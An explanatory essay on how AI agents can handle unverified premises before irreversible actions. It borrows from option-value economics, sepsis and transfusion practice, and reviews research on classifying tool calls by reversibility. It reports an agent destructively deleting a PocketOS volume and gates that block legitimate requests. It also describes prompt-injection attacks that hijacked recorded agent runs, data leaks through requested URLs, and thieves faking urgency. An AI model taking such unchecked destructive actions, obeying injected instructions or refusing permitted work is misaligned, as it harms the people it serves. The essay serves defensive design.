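An agent can sometimes learn more by waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied what this is worth when a decision cannot be reversed. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) uses the example of choosing whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. The owner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but cannot undo development. If the future benefits are uncertain now and will become clear later, preserving the land has an extra value, which Fisher calls option value, because the owner can decide after learning what those benefits are.

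Suppose an agent is deciding whether to permanently delete an old backup. Deleting it gains 10 if nobody needs it and loses 70 if somebody does. There is a 10% chance that somebody needs it, so deleting it now gains 2 on average, and an agent that compared only these gains and losses would go ahead. But the owner will reply tomorrow, and keeping the backup for another day loses only 1. If the agent waits and deletes the backup only if the owner agrees, it gains 8 on average. If waiting lost nothing, the average gain would be 9, which is 7 more than the gain from deleting now. This difference of 7 is the option value.

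*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a rule that leads to the same answer. An investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the loss from delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the loss from that mistake. Here the probability is 0.1 and the loss from the mistake is 70, so the agent should delete the backup now only if the loss from waiting would exceed 7. The rule ignores possible good news because it would not make the agent regret deleting the backup.

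Whether the agent should wait depends heavily on how easily the deletion can be undone. If the agent could restore the backup completely for a fee of 2, deleting it at once would gain 8.8 on average, slightly more than waiting.

Waiting also has option value only if the agent can learn something from it. If the backup's owner has left the company and nobody else can answer, waiting costs money and tells the agent nothing new. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point and adds that waiting can do irreversible harm. Its example is climate policy, where governments that wait for better science allow more warming in the meantime. Similarly, an agent that waits until it is certain before closing a security hole leaves the system open to attack in the meantime.

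Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered decisions about whether to act, and most tool calls are decisions of this kind. When the decision is how much to do, uncertainty does not always favour holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty favours holding back in more cases than economists had recognized, but there are exceptions, such as when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

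### Poor estimates of probability

An agent can follow all these rules and still choose badly if its probabilities are wrong. In the shipping example with an error cost of 100, an agent that puts the chance of a wrong address at 1% will ship without checking, expecting to lose 1 per package. If the true chance is 20%, it will lose an average of 20 per package, while checking would have cut the loss to 5.6.

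The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because at that error cost checking is the best choice for any probability between 2.4% and 44%. The agent could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and still make the right decision. The serious danger is extreme overconfidence, which raw confidence scores showed in ToolSandbox.

Recalibrating the scores fixed this, and Wang and colleagues tested how many training cases recalibration needs. With a tenth of the training data, the gate allowed a harmful action in 3.40% of cases and blocked 14% of the safe ones. With half the data, it made neither kind of error. However, the training cases came from the same simulation as the test cases. A company deploying an agent may have few records of which memories turned out to be wrong.

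The checker's reliability is also an estimate, and it may depend on the cutoff used. Many medical tests return a measurement, and the doctor chooses the cutoff that counts as positive. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the best cutoff depends on how probable the disease was before the test, and that treating a test's accuracy as fixed leads to too little testing. An agent could also check too little when its address checker returns a match score. If it applies the same cutoff to every score, it may discard information that would have made the check worthwhile.

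### Missed premises

The calculation covers only premises that somebody listed. If PocketOS's agent never considered whether another environment used the volume, it would not have calculated the value of checking.

Wang and colleagues tested how well AMV-Guard identifies premises when the tools or the wording are unfamiliar. With tools like those in its training data, it found every critical premise and allowed no harmful actions. With unfamiliar types of data and tool descriptions, it found 92.45% of the critical premises and allowed a harmful action in 15.19% of cases. The written rules found only 12.58% of the critical premises when the tools were new, so the gate depended mainly on the language model.

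Missing a few premises can do more damage than estimating probabilities roughly, because an agent may still check a premise whose probability it estimated poorly but will never check one it left off the list. The gate's output also gives no sign of the omission, since every premise on the list passes.

### Losses that nobody can price

Someone also has to decide how bad each error would be. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this decision by changing only the size of the loss in 500 cases. When they set it low, AMV-Guard never checked. At a medium setting, it checked 15.8% of cases and allowed a harmful action in 64.2%, because the expected loss seemed tolerable. At a high setting, it checked 62.8% and allowed no harmful actions. A company that rates a serious loss as medium would get the same 64.2% rate of harmful actions, even with the gate working as designed.

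The simulations did not measure damage to reputation, delayed effects or harm to people affected indirectly, so the harm rates above exclude them. Such losses are hard to quantify, and the losses from declining are equally hard to quantify.

When experts are asked directly for a threshold, their answers can differ widely from the calculated one. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis is around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the medical literature, so the gap arose when they combined those estimates into a threshold. One likely reason is that doctors regard harm from an unnecessary treatment as worse than equal harm from an untreated disease. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including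 cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

That may be a reasonable value judgement, and the formula can include it if someone states it openly. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues do this by multiplying the harm by a number that represents how much the patient minds it. They also warn against counting the same risk twice. A company would make this mistake if it rated the harm of a misdelivered package as low because misdeliveries are rare, since the probability already accounts for their rarity.

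A rough estimate of what an error would cost is often enough to decide. In the shipping example, the agent should check first if an error would cost 50, and also if it would cost 250, so nobody needs to settle which figure is right. If the cost could be anywhere from 200 to 2,000, the choice between checking and declining depends on a figure nobody knows, and a person should make the decision.

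## How doctors act before test results arrive

Doctors who suspect sepsis usually have to decide on treatment before the laboratory can confirm an infection. In sepsis, an infection makes the patient's organs fail, and about 13 million people a year die of causes related to it. Antibiotics can save a patient with sepsis but don't help one whose illness has another cause. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international guideline for adults, sets out what doctors should do while they are still unsure.

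### Urgency and probability

The guideline sorts patients by how likely they are to have sepsis and whether they are in septic shock, a more dangerous form in which the circulation is failing. Sepsis is "probable" if it is the most likely diagnosis, and "possible" if another diagnosis is also likely. The rules cover antimicrobials, mostly antibiotics.

| Patient | What the doctor should do | Strength of the recommendation |
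|---|---|---|
| Probable or definite sepsis, with or without shock | Give antimicrobials immediately, ideally within one hour | Strong |
| Possible sepsis with shock | Give antimicrobials immediately, ideally within one hour | Strong |
| Possible sepsis without shock | Investigate quickly, and treat within three hours if concern about infection persists | Conditional |
| Infection unlikely, no shock | Hold off and monitor the patient closely | Conditional |

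If two patients are equally likely to have sepsis, doctors give antibiotics at once to the one in shock because delay is more dangerous for that patient. The action threshold is lower for the sicker patient, as it was in the South African tuberculosis survey.

The three hours start when a doctor first suspects sepsis. During that time the doctor may take more history, examine the patient again and order tests. If bacterial infection becomes the most likely explanation after forty minutes, the patient should get antibiotics then. If the doctor is still seriously concerned when the three hours are up, the patient gets them anyway, so nobody has to decide at the deadline what to do about the remaining doubt. For hospitals that can't get test results quickly, an expert panel quoted by Prescott and colleagues recommended treating without delay if concern persists.

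A screening score based on pulse, breathing and other vital signs is often the first reason to suspect sepsis. In a study of 221,429 ambulance records, the best of these scores flagged 73.1% of the patients with sepsis, but only 6.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A positive score is therefore a reason to assess the patient, but far too weak a reason to give antibiotics. The guideline suggests that ambulance crews give antibiotics only if sepsis is probable or definite, the patient's blood pressure is low, and assessment at a hospital is more than an hour away.

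### Taking a sample before treatment

Doctors should collect blood cultures before the first dose of antibiotics if they can, because the drugs kill some of the microbes that the laboratory tries to grow from the sample. In a study of 325 emergency patients, 31.4% of cultures taken before treatment were positive, compared with 19.4% of those taken a median of 70 minutes after it. But Prescott and colleagues also warn doctors not to delay the first dose to collect the sample, particularly if the patient's blood pressure is low.

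The culture result arrives too late to affect that dose, but it is still worth having because it can change later ones. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about tuberculosis that affects the lining of the brain. A test may be useful even if the doctor will start treatment whatever it finds, since it may reveal drug resistance or point to a different disease. An agent calculating the value of a check should therefore count later decisions as well as the current one.

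Once the laboratory has identified the microbe and the drugs that work against it, doctors should stop any drugs the patient doesn't need or switch to ones that act on fewer kinds of bacteria. *Hot off the presses* (Windsor, 2026) notes that this recommendation went from conditional to strong in 2026. The guideline also suggests cutting back if nothing grows in the final cultures.

A negative culture doesn't rule out infection, however, because blood cultures are positive in only 10% to 20% of patients with sepsis. Doctors should stop treatment altogether when they find, or strongly suspect, another cause of the illness, and they should keep looking for one after treatment starts. An agent that records a premise as verified because it searched for evidence against it and found none makes a similar mistake to a doctor who takes a negative culture as proof that there is no infection.

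A test can also be useful for deciding when to stop treatment but not whether to start it. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* page suggests that doctors not use procalcitonin, a substance in the blood that tends to rise during bacterial infections, to decide whether to begin antimicrobials. If doctors are unsure how long to continue treatment, the page suggests using procalcitonin alongside their own assessment to decide when to stop. A likely reason is that a falsely reassuring result is more dangerous before the patient has had any treatment than after several days of it.

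### Weak evidence and too many antibiotics

The evidence for all these time limits has very low certainty, the lowest grade on the scale the panel used. The panel combined two randomized trials with 44 observational studies, 42 of which covered 190,896 patients. Patients who got antibiotics earlier died less often, but the margins of error included the possibility of no effect. The pattern was most consistent among patients in shock. Patients treated early may also differ from the rest in ways that affect survival.

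The two trials don't settle whether giving antibiotics sooner saves lives. In one trial of 872 emergency patients, those treated under a one-hour protocol got antibiotics 73 minutes sooner. Their estimated risk of death was 19% lower, but the true effect could have been anything from a 52% reduction to a 39% increase. In the other trial, patients who got antibiotics in the ambulance received them 96 minutes sooner than usual, and there was no difference in deaths at 28 days. Most patients in both trials were not in shock, so the results are weak evidence about patients in shock, for whom speed probably matters most.

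The panel still made strong recommendations for shock and probable sepsis because so many of these patients die, and it doubts anyone can run a trial large enough to be sure. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine podcast *Key Updates for the 2026 Adult Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines* (2026), Prescott said doctors should follow a strong recommendation for about 95% of patients and a conditional one for perhaps two-thirds.

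The main objection to early treatment is that many people get antibiotics they don't need. Prescott and colleagues put the share of patients who turn out not to have a bacterial infection at 10% to 30%, though the share may be much higher in some hospitals. *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit* cites a study of 2,579 patients with suspected sepsis in which only 43% of those treated with antibiotics were likely to have had an infection. It also cites a study of nearly 50,000 cases in New York State, in which each hour of delay made no significant difference to deaths among patients who didn't need drugs to support their blood pressure.

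Unnecessary antibiotics can have side effects, and they disrupt the useful bacteria in the gut. They also promote resistant bacteria, which harm future patients. A treatment threshold based only on the benefit and harm to the current patient will be too low because it omits the harm to future patients.

A rule can also lead doctors to treat more often than it requires. In *Clinicians’ decision-making about broad-spectrum antibiotic prescribing for suspected maternal sepsis during childbirth*, 24 British clinicians said that guidelines and fear of missing a case made them feel compelled to start antibiotics. They regarded resistance and side effects as the smaller risk. Kathryn Pendleton, an intensive care specialist at the University of Minnesota, said in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that doctors have time to run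 tests and reassess if there is a reasonable chance that the patient doesn't have sepsis. The three-hour rule already gave them that time in 2021, so written guidance may not be enough to prevent the extra treatment.

### Blood that nobody has matched to the patient

A patient who is bleeding to death may need red blood cells before the laboratory can test whether they are compatible. *Emergency provision of red cells*, from the Australian blood service Lifeblood, gives hospitals three options: group O cells immediately with no tests, cells of the patient's own blood group in 10 minutes, or fully tested cells in 30 to 40 minutes. Whichever they choose, staff should take a blood sample before the transfusion, because donated cells would complicate later tests.

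Group O cells are safe for most people, but some patients have antibodies that destroy them, often because of an earlier transfusion or pregnancy. *Risks and adverse outcomes associated with emergency-release red blood cell transfusion* (2013) examined records of 1,407 patients for whom hospital staff released 4,144 units without full matching. Seven patients received incompatible units, and nobody reported an acute reaction in which the body destroyed the new cells.

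*Remote Dispensing of Emergency Release Red Blood Cells* (2022) reported a worse result. Of 935 patients, 30 had a relevant antibody, either at the time or in their records. The emergency department kept the blood in a refrigerator electronically linked to the blood bank. When a nurse entered the patient's identity to open it, a technologist could look up earlier test results and phone the department if there might be a problem. Technologists stopped incompatible blood this way in 15 cases. In six others, staff considered the transfusion urgent. Four of those patients had an acute reaction, and one died from it.

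Acute reactions affected only 0.4% of all the patients, but they affected four of the six at high risk. An agent that relies on a low average error rate could miss a similar group of high-risk cases. Looking up a record takes far less time than a full match, and the technologist can do it while the nurse collects the blood, so it adds little delay.

Hospitals also limit who can skip the tests and how much blood they can use. At West China Hospital, an authorized emergency doctor can start a transfusion without the tests, and the blood bank issues at most four units, within 15 minutes, according to *Status survey of uncrossmatched type O suspended RBCs*. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (1975) requires a record of every such emergency, including a justification signed by a physician.

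### Overnight scans and status labels

At many hospitals, a trainee radiologist reads urgent scans overnight, doctors treat patients based on that reading, and a senior radiologist reviews it in the morning. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two readings for 993 scans at a hospital in Nottingham. The senior radiologists changed 14.5% of the reports. In 5.6% the change could have affected treatment, and in 1.8% the trainee had made a major error. A review two years later found no documented harm to the patients whose reports had changed.

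In 45 of the 56 reports with a potentially important error, the trainee had failed to mention something visible on the scan. A doctor can't detect such an omission from the report alone, so someone has to look at the scan again.

Corrections can also come too late to act on easily. In *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013) asked emergency doctors at a Toronto hospital to flag revised readings that mattered clinically. The doctors flagged only 28 of 18,185 images, a far lower rate than in Nottingham, partly because they decided for themselves what to report. The revisions took 8.6 hours on average, and 19 of the 28 patients had left the emergency department before theirs arrived. In about a third of the cases, the error made the patient sicker and lengthened their stay, according to *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal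 imaging by on-call radiology residents*.

Electronic health records give each result a status so that readers know how much to trust it. In FHIR, a common standard for exchanging these records, a preliminary result is early and may still change. A final result is complete, and an authorized person has checked it. An amended result has changed since it became final. Software can use the status to display a warning or delay an automatic step until the result is final.

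Whoever amends a test result has to tell the people who used it, because changing the status in the record doesn't alert a doctor who has already read the old result. Doctors may receive as many as 1,000 laboratory results a week, so they are unlikely to reopen old ones to check for changes. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites a study in which laboratories corrected 0.01% of their results, but documented telling the responsible person in only 58% of those cases.

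### Results that arrive after the patient has gone home

Following up on a test result is harder after the patient leaves the hospital, because the doctor who ordered the test may no longer be responsible for the patient. *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (Roy et al., 2005) studied 2,644 patients discharged from two hospitals. Results came back after discharge for 41% of them, and 9.4% of those results potentially called for action. When the researchers asked doctors about 105 of these potentially actionable results, the doctors had been unaware of 65, and they agreed that eight of the 65 needed urgent action. The study could not show whether the doctors' not knowing harmed any patient.

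*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* describes a child who reported pain when urinating the night before leaving the hospital. The doctor on duty ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture grew bacteria, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child returned with sepsis and needed intensive care before recovering.

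Discharge summaries often leave out pending tests, so the next doctor reads the summary as complete. In a study reported by American Medical News (2009), only a quarter of the summaries mentioned any pending tests, and only 13% listed all of them.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* cites research in which sending a test result to two doctors doubled the risk that neither would follow up, presumably because each expected the other to do it. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* reports that checklists and email alerts help, although it is often unclear who is responsible for acting on them. One named person should have that responsibility and explicitly hand it over when they go off duty.

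### Diagnostic momentum

A provisional diagnosis can seem more certain as people pass it on, even if nobody has found new evidence for it. Doctors call this diagnostic momentum. A paramedic might report "possible sepsis", a nurse might shorten this to "sepsis" at the next handover, and the ward doctor might then read it as an established diagnosis and stop looking for alternatives. Each person has reason to trust the one before. Starting treatment also makes the diagnosis look more certain than it is, since the next doctor may assume that a colleague had good reason to prescribe antibiotics.

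Prescott and colleagues use the same term, momentum, for the way a warning from the ambulance gets a patient assessed and treated sooner. Hospitals need handovers to convey both the urgency and the doubt, so staff have to pass on the word "possible", the reasons for suspicion and the tests still outstanding. The discharge summaries show how easily outstanding tests get left out, but not how often a wrong provisional diagnosis comes to be accepted as fact.

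AI agents face the same problem when one passes an unchecked conclusion to another, but software can at least stop the receiving agent from removing the label that marks the conclusion as unchecked.

### Five parts an agent can borrow

These medical practices suggest five things to settle before an agent acts on unverified information. Suppose an agent that guards a company's customer accounts suspects that a thief has logged in to one. Locking the account would stop a thief but shut out a genuine customer. The company has authorized the agent to lock accounts temporarily.

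| Part | Medical example | Suspected stolen login |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of infection in a patient whose organs are failing | A login from a new country, followed by a request to change the password |
| Time limit | Three hours to investigate possible sepsis without shock | Ten minutes to investigate, then lock the account if serious doubt remains |
| Preserved sample | Blood cultures before the first dose | A copy of the login records before the lock closes the session |
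| Named person | The senior radiologist who reviews the overnight scan | The security engineer on duty |
| Stopping rule | Stop antibiotics if another cause explains the illness | Unlock the account if the customer confirms the login by phone |

An agent that sets a time limit for checking must also decide beforehand what it will do if it is still unsure when time runs out. Otherwise it could spend ten minutes checking and still not know how to proceed. The choice depends on which error would be worse. In a suspected theft, the agent should lock the account, because a short lockout is less harmful than a theft. If it is still unsure about deleting a file, it should leave the file alone.

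The stopping rule has to work even if no clear answer arrives. If the customer never answers the phone, the account could stay locked for weeks, much as a patient could stay on antibiotics after every culture comes back negative. The company could have the lock expire each day unless the engineer still has a reason to renew it.

Each medical study covers one or two of these parts. The studies don't show how well all five would work together, in a hospital or in software.

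### Where the comparison fails

Sepsis rules favour early treatment because waiting can kill the patient, and few tasks people give agents are as urgent. The credential mismatch at PocketOS would not have got worse while the agent asked Crane about it. An agent that acted as readily as doctors do, without the same urgency, would take risks with no benefit.

Unlike bacteria, people can fake urgency to manipulate an agent. A thief can send a message saying that a payment must go out within five minutes. If the agent lowers its threshold for acting whenever something sounds urgent, the thief can easily get around its checks. The agent should therefore confirm the urgency too, using a source that the sender doesn't control.

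Hospital patients stay under observation, so a nurse will probably notice if the antibiotics aren't working, even if the laboratory never calls. An agent is often closer to a doctor whose patient has gone home, because it stops running when it finishes its task, and whoever receives the result may not know that a check is outstanding.

The review of overnight scans works because the senior radiologist has more training and looks at the original images. A second copy of the same model may miss the same things as the first, and if it reads only the first copy's report, it can't find what the report left out. A signed justification from an agent is also worth less, because a doctor who signs for unmatched blood can lose their job over it and a model has nothing comparable to lose.

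Doctors can also give many treatments a little at a time. If a patient turns out not to have sepsis after a few doses of antibiotics, the doctor can cancel the rest. An agent can sometimes work this way too, for example by sending ten emails and waiting for replies before it sends a thousand. But a command to delete a database does all its damage at once, so the agent can't limit the harm by stopping partway.

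## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

An agent can act on a doubtful premise if someone can undo the result with little effort or expense. But sorting actions as either reversible or permanent doesn't work well for many ordinary ones. Suppose an agent books a hotel room with a $20 cancellation fee. If the booking counts as reversible, the agent may run up fees by booking and cancelling freely, but if it counts as permanent, the agent has to treat a $20 risk like the deletion of a company's database. These categories also leave out who can undo the action. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but neither Crane nor the agent could have.

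### Five classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts everything back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
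| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | Revoking a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Emailing a confidential document to a customer | Never act without explicit approval |

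If a call has several effects, it takes the class of the most serious one. An unclassified tool counts as R4. In the gate that Waghmare and Sufi built, R2 to R4 calls need approval, while R0 and R1 calls follow the user's existing permissions.

A call belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the whole earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
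- The agent already has permission to write that state back without anyone's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of every change may contain the old values, but the agent may not have permission to restore them. Restoring a backup doesn't help once outsiders have seen private information. If an agent publishes a salary list and takes it down five minutes later, the website is back to normal, but anyone who saw the list still knows the salaries.

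### How the details of a call change its class

An action's class depends on what the agent asks a tool to do, since the same database tool can read a table or delete it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify a call by the most serious effect the tool could have, and lower the class only for narrowly defined forms of the call. A database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can still run functions that change data, so checking for that keyword is not enough to lower the class.

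Whether an action can be undone also depends on timing. Writing an email draft is restorable because the agent can delete it before anyone reads it. Sending the same text to a customer is irreversible, even if the mail system can later delete the message. An action can also become irreversible without anyone doing anything further. Deleting a Railway volume, for example, becomes irreversible when the 48-hour recovery window ends.

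Later edits cause a less obvious problem. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, and in some tests a simulated colleague edited it afterward. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's work, and the results were the same for all four versions of the file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Merge the old text with later edits |
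|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agent's edit undone | Agent's edit undone | Agent's edit undone |
| The colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | Agent's edit undone, colleague's work kept |
| The colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, had a similar problem. The usual way to undo a saved version is to step back one version. If a colleague had saved another version since, this removed the colleague's version from the branch and kept the agent's. In a small SQLite database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed. An agent should check for later work before it restores anything, and leave the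 decision to a person if the changes overlap.

The SQLite tool also made each update final before returning a result, so a later rollback had nothing to discard. The researchers solved this by saving the old value first, which let them reverse the update if nobody had changed the row since. If someone had, the reversal did nothing.

Even closing a browser tab can be undone in some cases but not in others. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. The tests were small and used invented data. The edits also came one after another, so the tests do not show what happens when two people write at the same time.

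### Disagreement over the classes

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help classify 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. R4 therefore contains more than half of the tools that can change something.

Sufi then gave 148 ratings to a sample of the tools, and only 75 matched the original class. He rated 67 tools as harder to undo and six as easier. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, where disagreement was greatest, so weighting each class by its share of the full list would raise agreement to about 74%. But Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 R1 ratings, and R1 tools are the ones an agent may use to change things without asking. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

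The review is weak evidence about which ratings are right, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and he approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. No independent reviewer has rated the tools.

Developers already have a simpler way to describe a tool's risks. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. If the developer leaves the hints out, software should assume that the tool makes destructive changes and reaches outside systems. Software should also not rely on hints from an untrusted server, since they may be inaccurate.

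When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, 118 of the 481 tools they could compare fell into a different class from the one on their list. For 61 of those tools, the difference would change whether the agent needs approval. No combination of hints corresponds to R2, because no hint covers whether a second action could offset the first. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, count five proposals for new hints.

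### A test on recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether their gate would catch harmful actions by applying it to records of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in simulated offices, banks, shops and similar settings. In 949 of these runs, the data the agent read contained instructions hidden there by an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

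| Rule | Attack actions needing approval | Approval requests in 1,209 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before any change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's gate | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The gate caught 11 more attack actions with only nine more requests. This gain came from an extra rule, not from the five classes. The rule treats a web visit as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the user has approved the site. An agent can leak information just by visiting a page, because it can put the information in the address it requests. Without the rule, the gate caught the same 18 actions as asking before every change.

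The classes also did little to reduce interruptions, though that is a main reason for having them. The gate would have required approval for more than one in five calls in normal runs. The test could not show whether the gate would prevent harm, because the runs had already finished and a user might have approved the attacker's action.

### Saving the earlier state in advance

An agent can sometimes move an action into a safer class by preparing for its reversal. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, do this for groups of agents working on the same systems. Every tool that changes something has three parts:

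1. **Prepare** saves whatever a reversal would need.
2. **Execute** makes the change.
3. **Reverse** is a script that restores the earlier state.

Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves the database's structure and all its rows, because the deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it. For a smaller action, such as changing how many copies of a program are running, the tool only has to save the old number.

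The developer marks tools as unrecoverable if they send outside email or make payments, because no script can reverse those actions. CoAgent puts agents in a fixed order and delays calls to these tools until the agents ahead of the caller have committed their work.

To test whether tools like this are practical, the researchers gave agents 71 troubleshooting tasks on a cloud system and had another agent build tools as they were needed. That agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and each of those had an executable script to reverse them. The agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, while an agent typing its own commands completed 45. The researchers attribute the improvement to the tool list, which gave the agents ideas about what to look at, so the result is not evidence that being able to undo changes helped.

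CoAgent deletes the saved copies when an agent commits its work, so the scripts can't reverse an error that someone finds the next day. They also depend on every change going through CoAgent. If a person changed the same setting directly, a script could overwrite that change.

Waghmare and Sufi's gate lowers an action to R1 only after receiving confirmation that the earlier state has been saved. In their file tests, the gate withheld the edit every time saving was unavailable. In the recorded runs, saving copies would have removed only one of 1,904 approval requests, because only 15 of 59 additions to files qualified and only one of those was in a normal run.

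The copy also has to survive the action, and PocketOS's backups at first seemed not to have survived. An agent should save the earlier state somewhere its command cannot affect, and confirm that it can restore that state from there.

### Searching for an inverse at the last moment

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to reverse an action only once the agent proposes it. Its gate uses a handwritten list of which tools reverse or offset which others, then checks whether the current state allows the reversal. An action with an exact inverse can score up to 1, one that can only be offset scores less depending on what would be lost, and an irreversible one scores 0. A plan gets the score of its weakest step, so a plan with steps scoring 1, 0.99 and 0.81 gets 0.81 and passes the cutoff of 0.80. Adding an irreversible payment would lower the plan's score to 0.

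The researchers tested the gate with six mostly small models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. The gate raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.291 to 0.473 on airline tasks, but the strongest model on those tasks, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.660 to 0.541. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks, where the gate often blocked returns and exchanges. That score may have fallen because the gate blocked legitimate requests that were hard to reverse.

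The search may not have helped even where scores rose. In one version of the airline test, the researchers allowed only exact inverses. Since the list had none for airline tools, the gate blocked almost every change. One small model's score rose by 0.087 with this version and by 0.080 with the full one. Weak models may make so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all of them helps.

POLAR never carries out the reversals it finds, so the test does not show whether they would work. It also saves nothing beforehand, so if a deletion destroys the only copy of some data, a tool that can add data back does not help.

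### Changing the plan halfway through

An agent may need to undo work because the user has changed their mind, even if everything the agent assumed was true. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If an agent has made a nonrefundable payment for an indoor dinner and the user now wants a barbecue, changing the plan won't recover the money.

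They measure this with a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. Their experiment used DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event. After the agent took its first action that was not exactly reversible, the user asked for something that conflicted with it. One version of the agent undid its work back to the first conflict and replanned from there. Another undid everything and started again. For comparison, a third knew about the change from the beginning. A separate model scored the results from 1 to 5.

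| Reversibility ratio | Knew from the beginning | Went back to the conflict | Started again | Steps discarded by starting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.93 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 3.83 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 3.52 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 15.1 |
| 25% | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 12.1 |

Going back to the conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and discarded at most one step on average. Tasks with a 100% ratio were the easiest to revise, but below that the ratio predicted difficulty poorly. The gap between the agent that went back and the one that knew from the beginning was 0.77 at a ratio of 75% and 0.44 at 25%. Zhai and colleagues report a gap of 0.87 at the lowest ratio, which does not match their scores.

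One weakness of the ratio is that it counts tools and ignores how often the agent uses them. An agent with ten tools, one of which makes payments, has a ratio of 90% whether it makes one payment or a hundred. The order of the steps also matters. In scripted simulations, nothing had to be undone when a change arrived before the first compensable action. An agent should therefore finish searching and drafting before it books or pays for anything, if the task allows.

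### How many real actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available figure. Of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible calls are this rare, an agent could check the premises behind every one and add only about eight checks per thousand calls.

Even a low rate of irreversible calls can add up over a long task. If they were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, so many tasks would have none and some would have several.

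The figure is also uncertain. Claude classified each call in isolation, so it could miss harm that built up over several steps, and it could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so the rate may be much higher for agents that handle payments or customer service. The figure is also a share of calls, while the 21% from Waghmare and Sufi's list is the share of tools that are irreversible. The two can differ widely because an agent may read a thousand files for each email it sends.

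### Harm from reversible actions

An action can be easy to undo and still do harm. Reading a patient's medical record changes nothing, so it belongs in R0, but it may violate the patient's privacy. A refund returns the money from a mistaken charge but does not help a customer who missed a rent payment in the meantime. The classes therefore cannot replace either limits on what an agent may do or an estimate of how bad an error would be.

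An undo may also fail. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, an interface that labels actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible and warns users what a rollback cannot restore. In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six attempts. Two comparison agents with no undo command failed in all eight of their attempts.

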